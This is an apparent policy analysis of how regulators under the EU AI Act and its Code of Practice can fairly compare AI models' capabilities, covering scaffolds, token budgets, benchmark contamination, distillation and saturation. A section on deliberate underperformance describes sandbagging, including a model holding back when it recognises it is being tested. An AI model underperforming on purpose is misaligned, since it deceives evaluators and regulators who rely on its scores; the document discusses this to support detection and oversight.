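Article 51 needs an overall measure, and the best would be an item response scale with a published list of benchmarks, a named reference model and a fixed margin. The scale wouldn't cover a model that is weak in general but dangerous in one field, though the Commission can designate such a model separately if it has an equivalent impact.

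Combining the results would not work for the Code of Practice. Model B, the smaller relative of model A, scored two points higher than A at exploiting software flaws, but its average over the four benchmarks is 52, compared with 55 for A. The average makes B look safely weaker and hides the one increase that matters. Under the Code, each score is checked separately, which avoids this problem. An item response scale is still useful if it combines several tests of the same danger, because this adds questions without mixing different skills, such as hacking and mathematics.

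Profiles need a small change before the regulator can use them for the same clause. Pacchiardi and colleagues' distances treat gains and losses alike, so a model could fail the comparison for being much weaker than its reference. The regulator should consider only the largest increase. The four cognitive domains are also too broad, so a profile for the Code would need a separate entry for each danger.

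Some measures show how far apart two models are but not which is more capable. These do suit clauses about similarity, such as New York's repealed definition of distillation. A profile could test whether the smaller model's capabilities were similar to the larger one's. High agreement between the models' answers, especially their wrong answers, would be some evidence that the developer had used the larger model in training, though two developers who trained on much the same data might get the same result without any copying. Low agreement wouldn't rule out such use, because a student model can learn a skill from its teacher and still make its own mistakes.

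## Give both models comparable prompting, tools and computing budget

In the trial table behind the Joint Research Centre formula, DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66 overall, the third lowest of the 33 models. R1 was one of the strongest openly available models of early 2025. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller and older model, scored −0.93. R1 writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, and Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that it kept running out of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before it submitted an answer.

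R1's score of 7% on GPQA-Diamond is a warning sign, because each question has four options and random guessing would get about 25%. A model that guessed would have to leave about 70% of the questions blank to score that low. QwQ-32B-Preview, another model that reasons at length, got 1.5% on the same benchmark but 80.5% on HumanEval, which suggests a similar fault. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that the table may contain other cases they haven't identified.

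A regulator who trusted the table would have excluded R1 from the AI Act's top class at the first screening step, because R1's score of 49.9% on MMLU-Pro is below the proposed 65% cut-off. R1's developer would have had no reason to point out the mistake.

### Three standards of fairness

Testers can run both models with the same scaffold, give each model the scaffold that suits it best, or give each the tools that a realistic user or attacker would have. This choice can change which model scores higher. Suppose testers run a hacking benchmark with a simple public scaffold, X, and a more elaborate one, Y. Model A scores 60 with X and 70 with Y, while model B scores 66 with X and 64 with Y.

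| Standard | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scaffold, X | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Same scaffold, Y | 70 | 64 | −6 |
| Best scaffold for each | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| Attacker who can get only X | 60 | 66 | +6 |

If B's provider must show that B scores at most three points higher than A, B fails with scaffold X and passes with scaffold Y. B also passes if each model uses its best scaffold. Both models average 65 across the two scaffolds.

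Using the same scaffold for both models takes little work and is easy to check, but a scaffold may suit one model better than the other. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct, so using either scaffold for both would have favoured one company's models.

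Giving each model its best scaffold comes closest to measuring capability, but it favors whichever model is tested with more scaffolds. Suppose five scaffolds are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the five scores will be about 2.3 points above the true score on average, which is most of a three-point margin. Testers should try the same number of scaffolds on each model, use practice tasks to choose the best one, and take the final scores from different tasks.

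The realistic standard limits the choice to tools that the relevant people could get. If Y is also public, a competent attacker would use Y with A and X with B, which is the same as giving each model its best scaffold. If Y is a company's private software, only the scores with X matter. This standard best suits a clause about harm, but someone has to describe the attacker first.

In applying the "match or exceed" definition in Article 3(64) of the Act, the main danger is comparing scores obtained under different test conditions. The capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models will often be scores that their developers obtained with elaborate scaffolds. A new model tested with a simple scaffold could score lower while being just as capable. The regulator should either retest the leading models under the new model's conditions or give the new model equally good tools.

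### How far scaffolds move scores

The leading model can change in practice too. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. Starace published the plan before collecting the data and gave each model three attempts at every question. One scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. Another divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, with the same model in all three roles.

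On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the simple ReAct scaffold and 84% with the more elaborate planner, actor and rater. Starace's figures imply that GPT-5.5 scored about 76% and 78% with the same two scaffolds, and its results stayed within about six points across all three scaffolds. GPT-5.5 was therefore about 20 points ahead with ReAct, and Opus was about 6 points ahead with the planner, actor and rater.

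Those figures exclude runs spoiled by a software fault that affected Anthropic's models. If those runs count as failures, Opus's score falls from 84% to about 70%, and GPT-5.5 leads with both scaffolds. The rule for failed runs can therefore determine which model leads, just as the scaffold can. ReAct also had a different web tool from the others, so the 28-point gain for Opus doesn't come only from how the scaffold organised the work.

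Opus had the largest gap of the three Anthropic models on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) seems to support the prediction. It gives a range of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet across several programming scaffolds, but only 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. However, the second range combines two versions of Opus, so it doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect. It would be unsafe to assume that the problem will disappear as models improve.

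The choice of scaffold can affect how many tokens a model uses more than how often it succeeds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that switching scaffolds changed a model's pass rate by no more than eight points, and most of those differences could have been chance. But the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight token limit, a scaffold that uses many tokens per solved task would run out long before one that uses few.

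The gap between models can change even when their order doesn't. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models with four scaffolds on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over the smaller Haiku 4.5 grew from one task to three when the scaffold included worked examples. But the test had only 15 tasks, and repeating a run could change a score by two, so the result justifies a larger test but isn't a reliable estimate.

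Setting both models to reason harder isn't a dependable remedy. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting left accuracy unchanged or reduced it in 21 of 36 comparisons. The settings also aren't equivalent between companies. In that study, "high" meant 4,096 tokens of reasoning for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI doesn't disclose the figure for its own.

### Are modest scaffolds enough for a comparison?

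For the programming benchmarks in their proposal, Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend a simple scaffold with a command line, a way to run Python and a tool for editing code. They argue that testers don't need the best scaffold because the law requires them to measure only relative differences between models. Epoch AI also says a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but it recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the strongest models can do.

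The argument is right only if a better scaffold would raise every model's score by about the same amount, so that the increase cancels out when testers subtract one score from the other. In the example of A and B, moving from X to Y adds 10 points to A's score and takes 2 from B's, so the gap changes by 12 points, four times the margin.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Using results from 22 benchmarks, including the nine on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, they separated lasting differences between models from differences that depend on the scaffold or the task. They defined reliability as the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects the differences of interest. A high value means a new test of the same kind would probably rank the models in much the same order.

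On the nine leaderboard benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold. For ranking the models alone, it was between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding tasks hardly helped. Even with infinitely many similar tasks, the reliability of the model rankings would rise by at most 0.10, because the limit is:

Reliability = M ÷ (M + F ÷ s)

Here M is the variation due to lasting differences between models, F is the variation due to particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and s is the number of scaffolds. If M and F are equal, reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two, or 0.8 with four.

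The estimates for individual benchmarks are rough because most had only two or three scaffolds. On the web-browsing benchmark, for example, the estimated agreement between two scaffolds' rankings was 0.15, but the 95% interval ran from almost zero to 0.58. The exact values don't affect the general point that results from a large set of tasks can measure the gap under one scaffold very precisely and still mislead about the models' relative capabilities.

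*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) offers some support for the Centre's argument. Using a selected part of each benchmark, Ndzomga predicted the order of agents with unfamiliar scaffolds much more accurately than their exact scores. Even in the hardest test, the predictions put about 90% of pairs in the right order. But each agent combined a model and a scaffold, so the study doesn't show that two models would keep their order if both changed scaffold.

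A modest scaffold is therefore good enough to separate a leading model from one far behind it, but not to judge a model near a legal threshold, where a few points decide the result. A regulator could start with one simple scaffold and then test any model within about ten points of the threshold with two or three others. For multiple-choice questions, which need little or no scaffold, the token limit matters more. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose settings for those tests that cover the style of prompt, the randomness and the number of runs, but not the token limit, which spoiled R1's results. The regulator would have to add that limit to its full instructions.

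### Computing budgets and crossing curves

A model's score usually rises with the number of tokens it is allowed to use on a task, but some models benefit more than others. In its hacking tests, UK AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. Model A might gain 10 points, and model B 20, each time the budget rises tenfold.

| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
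|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| 10 million | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 million | 60 | 70 | +10 |

With a three-point margin, B counts as no more capable than A at budgets up to about 20 million tokens, but not at larger ones. A provider that tested both models only at 1 million tokens would have matched their budgets exactly and still missed the danger at larger budgets.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measured such curves for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model had ten attempts at every task. In half of them, the software gave the model feedback on whether its answers were right. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget beyond the level typical of published tests.

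| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

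The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied by about as much as their averages, so the extra budget could easily have changed the gaps between models. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, the usual budget was already large enough that a regulator would have learned almost nothing from an expensive extension.

Newer models tend to gain more from larger computing budgets. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model with a budget of 2.5 million tokens had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a skilled human about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it had the same success rate on tasks that take about 4 hours. A tight budget can therefore understate a new model's lead over an old one, or make unequal models look equal. No model completed AISI's 20-hour simulated attack with less than 30 million tokens, so a test that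 used a smaller budget and counted only complete attacks would have given every model a score of zero.

UK AISI has defended a cap of 2.5 million tokens as a way to keep results comparable across models, while acknowledging that it understates what the models can do. The cap makes conditions equal and is useful for tracking progress with little compute. But if two models improve at different rates as the token budget grows, the gap between them changes with the budget, and a capped test measures only the gap at the cap.

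Testers also have to decide whether to divide a model's budget into several short attempts or use it all on one long attempt, counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If A gets one attempt and B gets ten, matching their total tokens doesn't make the test fair. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts beat one long attempt once the total budget passed about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, this took at least 23 million tokens. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts even at the largest budget.

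Scoring a model on its best of ten attempts is realistic only if the user can recognise success. An attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but may not be able to tell which of ten answers to an expert question is correct.

An attacker may be limited by money rather than tokens. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 for Claude Opus 4.1 and $1.25 for GPT-5, so the same money bought 12 times as many for GPT-5. In the example above, suppose A costs ten times as much per token as B. An attacker who can afford 1 million tokens of A can afford 10 million of B, and B then leads by 50 to 40, whereas it trails by 10 when both models get 1 million tokens.

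UK AISI reported that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59% in simulated attacks and required no particular technical skill from the operator. For a clause about misuse, testers should plot each model's performance against spending, up to the largest sum a realistic attacker would spend. They can stop earlier if both curves have clearly flattened.

### What Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires

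The Safety & Security Chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Providers must minimise the risk that a test understates what the model can do, or that the model deceives its testers. Suitable methods include fine-tuning the model, improving the prompts, and adjusting the computing budget, scaffold and tools.

Appendix 3.2 requires the provider's elicitation to at least match the abilities of people likely to misuse the model and the way the provider expects others to use it. Expected use includes any scaffolds the provider plans to offer. It also includes scaffolds already used with similar models, unless the provider can rule out similar use of its own model. A provider therefore can't test a model without scaffolding if it plans to sell it inside an elaborate programming agent.

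Appendix 3.4 also requires testing teams to have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers to find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower the scores. Where appropriate, teams must have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. A team that followed these rules would have had to investigate R1's blank answers before using its scores.

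These rules apply less clearly to the comparison that lets a provider treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer". The comparison uses "light-weight" benchmarks, but the better reading is that it still requires thorough elicitation. Appendix 2.2 requires providers to run the benchmarks under Measure 3.2, and Appendix 3 sets out the evaluations that Measure 3.2 requires. A provider could reply that Appendix 3 refers to evaluations during the *full* risk assessment, which the comparison is meant to shorten. But that reading would let providers use weak testing to justify an exemption from stronger testing.

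Appendix 3.2 does not expressly require the same elicitation effort for both models. A provider seeking the exemption has an incentive to elicit the reference model well and the new one badly. The duty to use state-of-the-art methods should prevent the worst cases, but a separate rule requiring equal effort would be easier to enforce.

An outsider could rarely tell from published reports whether two models had comparable prompting, tools and computing budgets. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, looked at what eight developers reported about elicitation for models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave some details, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba gave none.

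Even the detailed reports described different test conditions. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at hacking challenges, while Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 in its cybersecurity tests. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 72% with 12 attempts and more than 99% with 50. Two identical models could therefore differ by more than 27 percentage points solely because they were given different numbers of attempts.

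### Deliberate underperformance

A provider that wants a low score could train its model to do badly on the relevant tests, or test an unaltered model poorly. A model might also hold back on its own if it recognises that it is being tested. People call all three *sandbagging*, though the last involves no dishonesty by the provider.

Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage providers from deliberately scoring low, because a low score on a famous benchmark is bad advertising. This is plausible for science and mathematics, but much less so for hacking or weapons, where a low score makes a company look responsible. Hobbhahn and colleagues would also forbid providers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and would rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect violations.

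Their most useful proposal is that the regulator's result should prevail if the regulator gets a substantially better score *with the same methods the provider claimed to have used*. If a provider reports 62 for its new model, and the regulator repeats the test as described and gets 69, the regulator would use 69. Providers would then have little to gain from misreporting a test that the regulator might repeat.

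But the rule doesn't cover a provider that honestly describes a poor method, since the regulator would repeat the method and get the same result. The regulator should also be able to use better methods that were reasonably available, as providers that follow the Code are already expected to do under Appendix 3.2.

The regulator must then apply those methods to both models. A new model that scores 69 looks four points better than a reference model that scored 65 with the provider's method. But if the regulator's method raises the reference model's score to 71, the new model is two points behind. The regulator should also decide beforehand what "substantially" means, based on how much scores vary between repeated runs. Otherwise, by always taking the higher of two scores, it would mistake random variation for capability.

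### A record for both sides to sign

Before testing, the provider and the regulator should agree on a written record for both models, covering at least these settings:

| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, company running it, dates of the test and active safeguards |
| Scaffold | Version, prompts, worked examples, tools and internet access |
| Reasoning | Name of the setting and, if known, the number of tokens it allows |
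| Budget | Limits on tokens, money and time, for each answer and each task |
| Attempts | Number, division of the budget, feedback to the model and rule for success |
| Machines | Memory and processor limits |
| Failed runs | Errors that justify a repeat, and errors that count as wrong answers |
| Effort | Number of scaffolds tried and staff days spent on each model |

Some seemingly trivial differences in test setup can affect results. When Epoch AI tried the same open models through different hosting companies, some companies cut answers off below their advertised limits. In one case, the chosen reasoning level was never passed to the model, so all three levels gave the same performance. Epoch AI also cites a report by the developer MiniMax that changing the software connection to its model changed the model's τ-bench score by 23 points. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace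 a model without changing the address customers use to reach it. According to Anthropic, a strict memory limit can stop a run during a momentary spike in memory use, even if the model would otherwise have finished the task.

A signed record isn't enough if the software doesn't do what the record specifies. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard was meant to eliminate common set-up errors, and its maintainers publish full logs. Yet *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found unnoticed errors in the leaderboard's customer-service results. The maintainers reproduced three of them and added disclosures within five weeks.

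Both sides should therefore read a sample of each model's failed runs and count how many ended in a crash, a refusal or an exhausted budget. If this happened in 2% of A's runs and 20% of B's, faults in the test could have lowered B's score by up to 20 points relative to A's. The testers should fix the cause and repeat the affected tasks for both models. They don't need to correct for an exhausted budget if the limit represents what a realistic attacker could afford.

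### Report the result as a range

The main result should use the standard the parties chose in advance. The testers should also report the smallest and largest gaps between the models across all the agreed scaffolds and budgets, including measurement error.

Take A and B with scaffolds X and Y again, and suppose the benchmark has 500 tasks, with one model right and the other wrong on 20% of them. The 90% confidence interval for each gap then extends about 3.3 points either way. The report could read as follows:

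> With the best available scaffold for each model, B scored 4 points lower than A (90% interval: 7.3 to 0.7 points lower). With the same scaffold for both, B scored between 6 points lower and 6 points higher. Including measurement error widens this range to 9.3 points in either direction.

Under the chosen standard, B is no more capable than A. But this finding depends on the scaffold, and an attacker limited to X would do better with B. A cautious regulator could grant an exemption only if the whole range stayed below the three-point margin, and B would fail that test.

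Suppose model D scores 52 with X and 58 with Y. It trails A by 8 points with X and 12 with Y, and the full range of the gap is 4.7 to 15.3 points. D passes under every standard tested, so there is no need to decide which scaffold was fair.

The range of gaps covers only the conditions the testers tried. A new scaffold could produce a gap outside it, so the report should list those conditions and shouldn't present the range as a 90% interval for every possible scaffold. Testers also shouldn't widen the range with absurd conditions, such as a token limit that prevents one model from answering. Including R1's blank answers as one end would have made the range wide enough to support almost any conclusion.

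## Check whether equal scores hide unequal models

Even under fair conditions, two models with equal scores can differ in capability. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same overall score, 61. On Epoch AI's index, Astra scored 166 and Sol 162, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on that index but beat Astra in software engineering.

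A tie is misleading if one model has already seen the questions, or if its developer trained it specifically for that test. A tie also means little if the test is too easy, too hard or too faulty to separate the two models.

### When one model has seen the questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because developers train on text from the web and people post benchmarks there.

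Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's questions leaked into the training data of model A, but none reached model B.

| Questions | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The leaked fifth | 95 | 67 |
| The other four-fifths | 60 | 67 |
| Whole benchmark | 67 | 67 |

The models tie, but B is seven points ahead on the questions that neither had seen. If A is the reference model and the allowed margin is three points, B's provider shouldn't get an exemption for models that are "no more capable", even though the tie suggests that B qualifies.

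A contaminated reference model puts the public at risk under "match or exceed" clauses too, because strong new models can score below its inflated score and so fall outside the clause. Contamination of the new model harms its developer, who may lose an exemption or take on duties meant for stronger models, though that developer did choose the training data.

If both models had seen the leaked questions and answered 95% of them correctly, B would score 72.6% and A 67%, a gap of 5.6 points instead of seven. Equal contamination therefore still makes models look more alike than they are.

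### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Each problem is a bug that programmers have already fixed in a public project. The model receives the bug report and the unfixed code, and hidden tests check its fix.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and dropped it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination. Engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct fixes for not using a particular function name, which the bug report never mentioned. Others checked for features that the report hadn't requested.

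The two faults reinforce each other, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the unstated name. In one problem, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced that setting. The model also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If memorization explained all 31, it added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score, more than twice a three-point margin. It may have added less, since some of the solutions may have been good guesses.

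OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, varying its approach over up to 15 turns. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the wording for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

This is strong evidence that the benchmark was contaminated, but it doesn't show which model gained the most, which is what matters for a legal comparison. Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its findings without labels for the individual problems. Outsiders therefore can't remove the suspect problems and score the models again.

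OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its models had memorised much less of it. But according to Ganhotra, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted evidence of memorisation beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score. Anthropic attached a similar note to its scores for Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories during the test. Searching the training data would not have revealed this copying, but removing the histories from the test computers would prevent it.

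The problem is older than these benchmarks. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan tested models on HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP. The models did between 32% and 62.5% better on the exercises most similar to their training data than on those least similar to it. The familiar exercises may also be easier, so contamination may not explain the whole difference.

### Four checks for contamination

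| Check | What testers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh parallel questions | Write new questions of the same kind and difficulty | Small effects, if the new set is short or not equally difficult |
| Private test set | Keep the questions off the web | Leaks through the people and companies that handle them |
| Dated questions | Use only questions published after both models' training data ended | New questions that closely resemble old ones |
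| Memorisation probe | Ask a model to recite questions or answers | Help from memory that the model can't recite |

With fresh questions, testers should look at how the gap between the models changes, because a fall in both scores may only mean that the new questions are harder. In the example, A would fall from 67% to about 60% while B stayed at 67%, so B would gain a lead of about seven points. If each set has 500 questions, and one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of them, the standard error of that change is about 2.8 points. Testers would detect a seven-point change about 80% of the time, but a three-point change less than a third of the time.

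Contamination can be large enough to matter even when tests don't detect it. Testers who have enough fresh questions to judge whether the models' scores fall within the margin should base the legal comparison on those questions alone, so they don't have to estimate how contaminated the old ones were. But the questions stop being fresh once testers send them to a provider's servers, unless the provider agrees not to keep them.

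A developer may have access to a test set that is otherwise private. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original problems for mathematicians, and all but 12 of its 338 problems are private. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI funded the set and has exclusive access to some of the problems. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved 32% of the problems, while Epoch AI measured 11%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points to differences in elicitation, which could explain the gap without any misuse of the problems. Still, a rival whose model tied with OpenAI's could reasonably object to the unequal access.

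A company can also keep its whole benchmark private. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal programming test, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no scores for other companies' models and no details of the problems. Such a result can't show how a model compares with a competitor's. Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with an account of how people checked the benchmark, what they removed and what they did to prevent leaks. Such an account would also be a sensible minimum requirement for a benchmark used in law.

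Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test built from private code that the firm licensed from companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8% of the tasks, far below the roughly 80% that leading models had reached on public tests. The whole difference should not be attributed to contamination, because the tasks are also harder and there are only ten of them.

Questions with known publication dates are a cheaper option. LiveCodeBench, for example, records when each of its programming problems appeared. Testers must choose problems published after both models' training data ended. A problem published in May is new to a model whose data ended in March but not to one whose data ended in June. Testers must also switch off web search, or the model may find the answer online.

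Some testers go further and use unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, but lists contamination as the one weakness that controlled testing doesn't remove. A solution may already exist in an obscure paper, or follow easily from results in a model's training data.

A *memorisation* probe can show that a model was exposed to a question, but it can't rule out exposure. A model may be unable to reproduce a fix and still recognise the problem well enough to solve it. Models also differ in how readily they reproduce text. OpenAI acknowledged that the three models it probed probably differed in capability, so the one that reproduced the most may not have benefited most from exposure. A probe can also produce false evidence of memorisation if its questions reveal the answers. GPT-5 had access to the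 answers when it questioned the models, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed them.

If testers distrust some questions, they should calculate the gap between the models' scores with and without those questions. If removing them changes the legal result, only the result without them should count, and testers may need to add replacements.

### Training aimed at a benchmark

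A developer can prepare a model for a test without showing it any of the test questions. For example, the developer could pay scientists to write thousands of questions in the style of GPQA-Diamond and train the model on those. Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposed ban on training with the test questions would not cover this.

Training on benchmark data is not new. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI confirmed in its GPT-4 report that the model's training included data from GSM8K and MATH, two mathematics benchmarks.

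If training on practice questions makes a model better at science, its capability has risen, and a law about capability should count the gain. The comparison is wrong only when the gain disappears outside the test. Testers can check for this by measuring the same skill another way, for example by removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark with answer options and 50% without them. After special training, it scores 72% and 54%, so only four of the 12 points it gained with the options carried over to the version without them. A rival that scores 72% with the options and 62% without them ties with the trained model on the benchmark but leads by eight points when the options are removed. As with fresh questions, the change in the gap between the models matters more than the drop in each model's score, because removing the options makes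 the test harder for every model.

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better programming ability must explain much of this, since models improved on many other tests at the same time. Training on similar problems, memorization and copied solutions could all have contributed too, and nobody can tell from the scores how much each did.

### Copies that match their teachers on tests

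Distillation can also produce equal scores from unequal models. A student model learns from its teacher's answers to a selection of questions, so it should do best on questions of the same kind. If a benchmark consists mostly of familiar kinds of question, the student can match the teacher's score without matching its ability to handle new ones.

| Kind of question | Share of benchmark (%) | Teacher (%) | Student (%) |
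|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Unfamiliar | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| Whole benchmark | 100 | 87 | 84.5 |

The student is 2.5 points behind overall, which is within a three-point margin if we ignore measurement error, but it is 25 points behind on unfamiliar questions.

There is little direct evidence of how large this effect is in current distilled models. The closest recent evidence concerns Kimi K3, Moonshot's open model from July 2026, which came close to the leading models on standard tests but did very badly on new problems. These results don't show how Moonshot trained the model, so they can't establish that distillation caused the gap.

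Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* reports scores of 92.93% for Kimi K3 and 93.43% for Claude Fable 5.1, a difference of one question, and 91.67% for the older GPT-5.2. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems in October 2026. The systems had 24 hours and no human help, and thirty experts graded the anonymised proofs. Systems lost points for wrong answers, to discourage guessing.

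GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, and the best system, which added software to direct Astra, solved nine. The system built on Kimi K3 solved none. Reviewers thought that system was generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's strongest model of December 2025, even though Kimi K3 had beaten the standard GPT-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond.

Even with only ten problems, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. If Astra and the Kimi K3 system had been equally likely to solve each of the seven problems that only one of them solved, Astra would have solved all seven less than 1% of the time. Lack of money doesn't explain the gap, since the Kimi K3 system cost about $2,000 to run and Astra cost $36. However, the software around Kimi K3 may have suited it badly, so the system's failure may not be due to the model itself.

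On proofs, open models also trail closed ones by more months than general benchmarks suggest. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind, but Kimi K3 came out seven months after GPT-5.2 Pro and still produced weaker proofs. First Proof considers the difference so large that it will test open and closed systems separately in its next round.

How much this difference matters depends on the clause. A model that can't solve new problems shouldn't count as matching the most advanced models, whatever its score on familiar questions. The difference may matter much less for a clause about misuse. If an attack needs only well-known techniques, a student model that has learned them is as dangerous as its teacher. The difference may also matter much less for a clause meant to catch copies, such as the one New York repealed, because a copy can still be weak on new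 problems.

Testers who suspect this kind of gap should report scores on familiar and new problems separately. If they have the teacher, they should also test it and compare how far the student falls behind it on each set.

### When a test becomes too easy

Hobbhahn and colleagues would exclude saturated benchmarks from their formula. They count a benchmark as saturated once the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its ceiling. The ceiling is normally 100%, but the regulator could lower it if some of the benchmark's own answers were wrong.

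Five of the six benchmarks they proposed in 2025 no longer work well. Some of the scores below are from 2025 or early 2026, and the best scores can only have risen since.

| Benchmark | Evidence | Saturated under the one-point rule? |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 90.1% | Not on this evidence |
| GPQA-Diamond | Three best scores of 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70% in September 2026 | No, unless the ceiling is lowered |
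| MATH, top level | GPT-5 scored about 98% | About one point short of it |
| HumanEval | Hobbhahn and colleagues thought it plausibly saturated by May 2025 | Probably |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best score of 80.9% when OpenAI dropped it in February 2026 | No, but contaminated and faulty |

The remaining benchmark, MLE-Bench, covers only machine learning projects. It couldn't support a comparison of general capability by itself.

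GPQA-Diamond shows how slowly the one-point rule detects saturation. Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated and has stopped running it on new models for that reason. Under the rule, it isn't saturated, because the third-best score is more than five points below 100%. A regulator would have to reject at least nine of the 198 questions to lower the ceiling enough for the benchmark to count as saturated. And once testers stop running a benchmark, nobody has the newest models' scores, which the rule requires.

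Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use a definition closer to what a comparison needs. A benchmark is saturated if the top models can't be told apart statistically and their scores are approaching the highest that anyone seems able to reach. Their index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error, giving a ratio R, and then calculates:

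Saturation = exp(−R²)

A result near 1 means the benchmark can't distinguish the leading models. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks studied were highly saturated, including 43% of those less than two years old. Benchmarks with more questions and those written by experts tended to be less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, but only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

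The index depends on how a benchmark's questions are counted, and that choice could change a legal result. To stop large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions when they estimate the standard error. GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions count as 14, and the scores from Vals AI give an index of about 0.97, which is very high. If all 198 questions count, the index is about 0.64, which is moderate.

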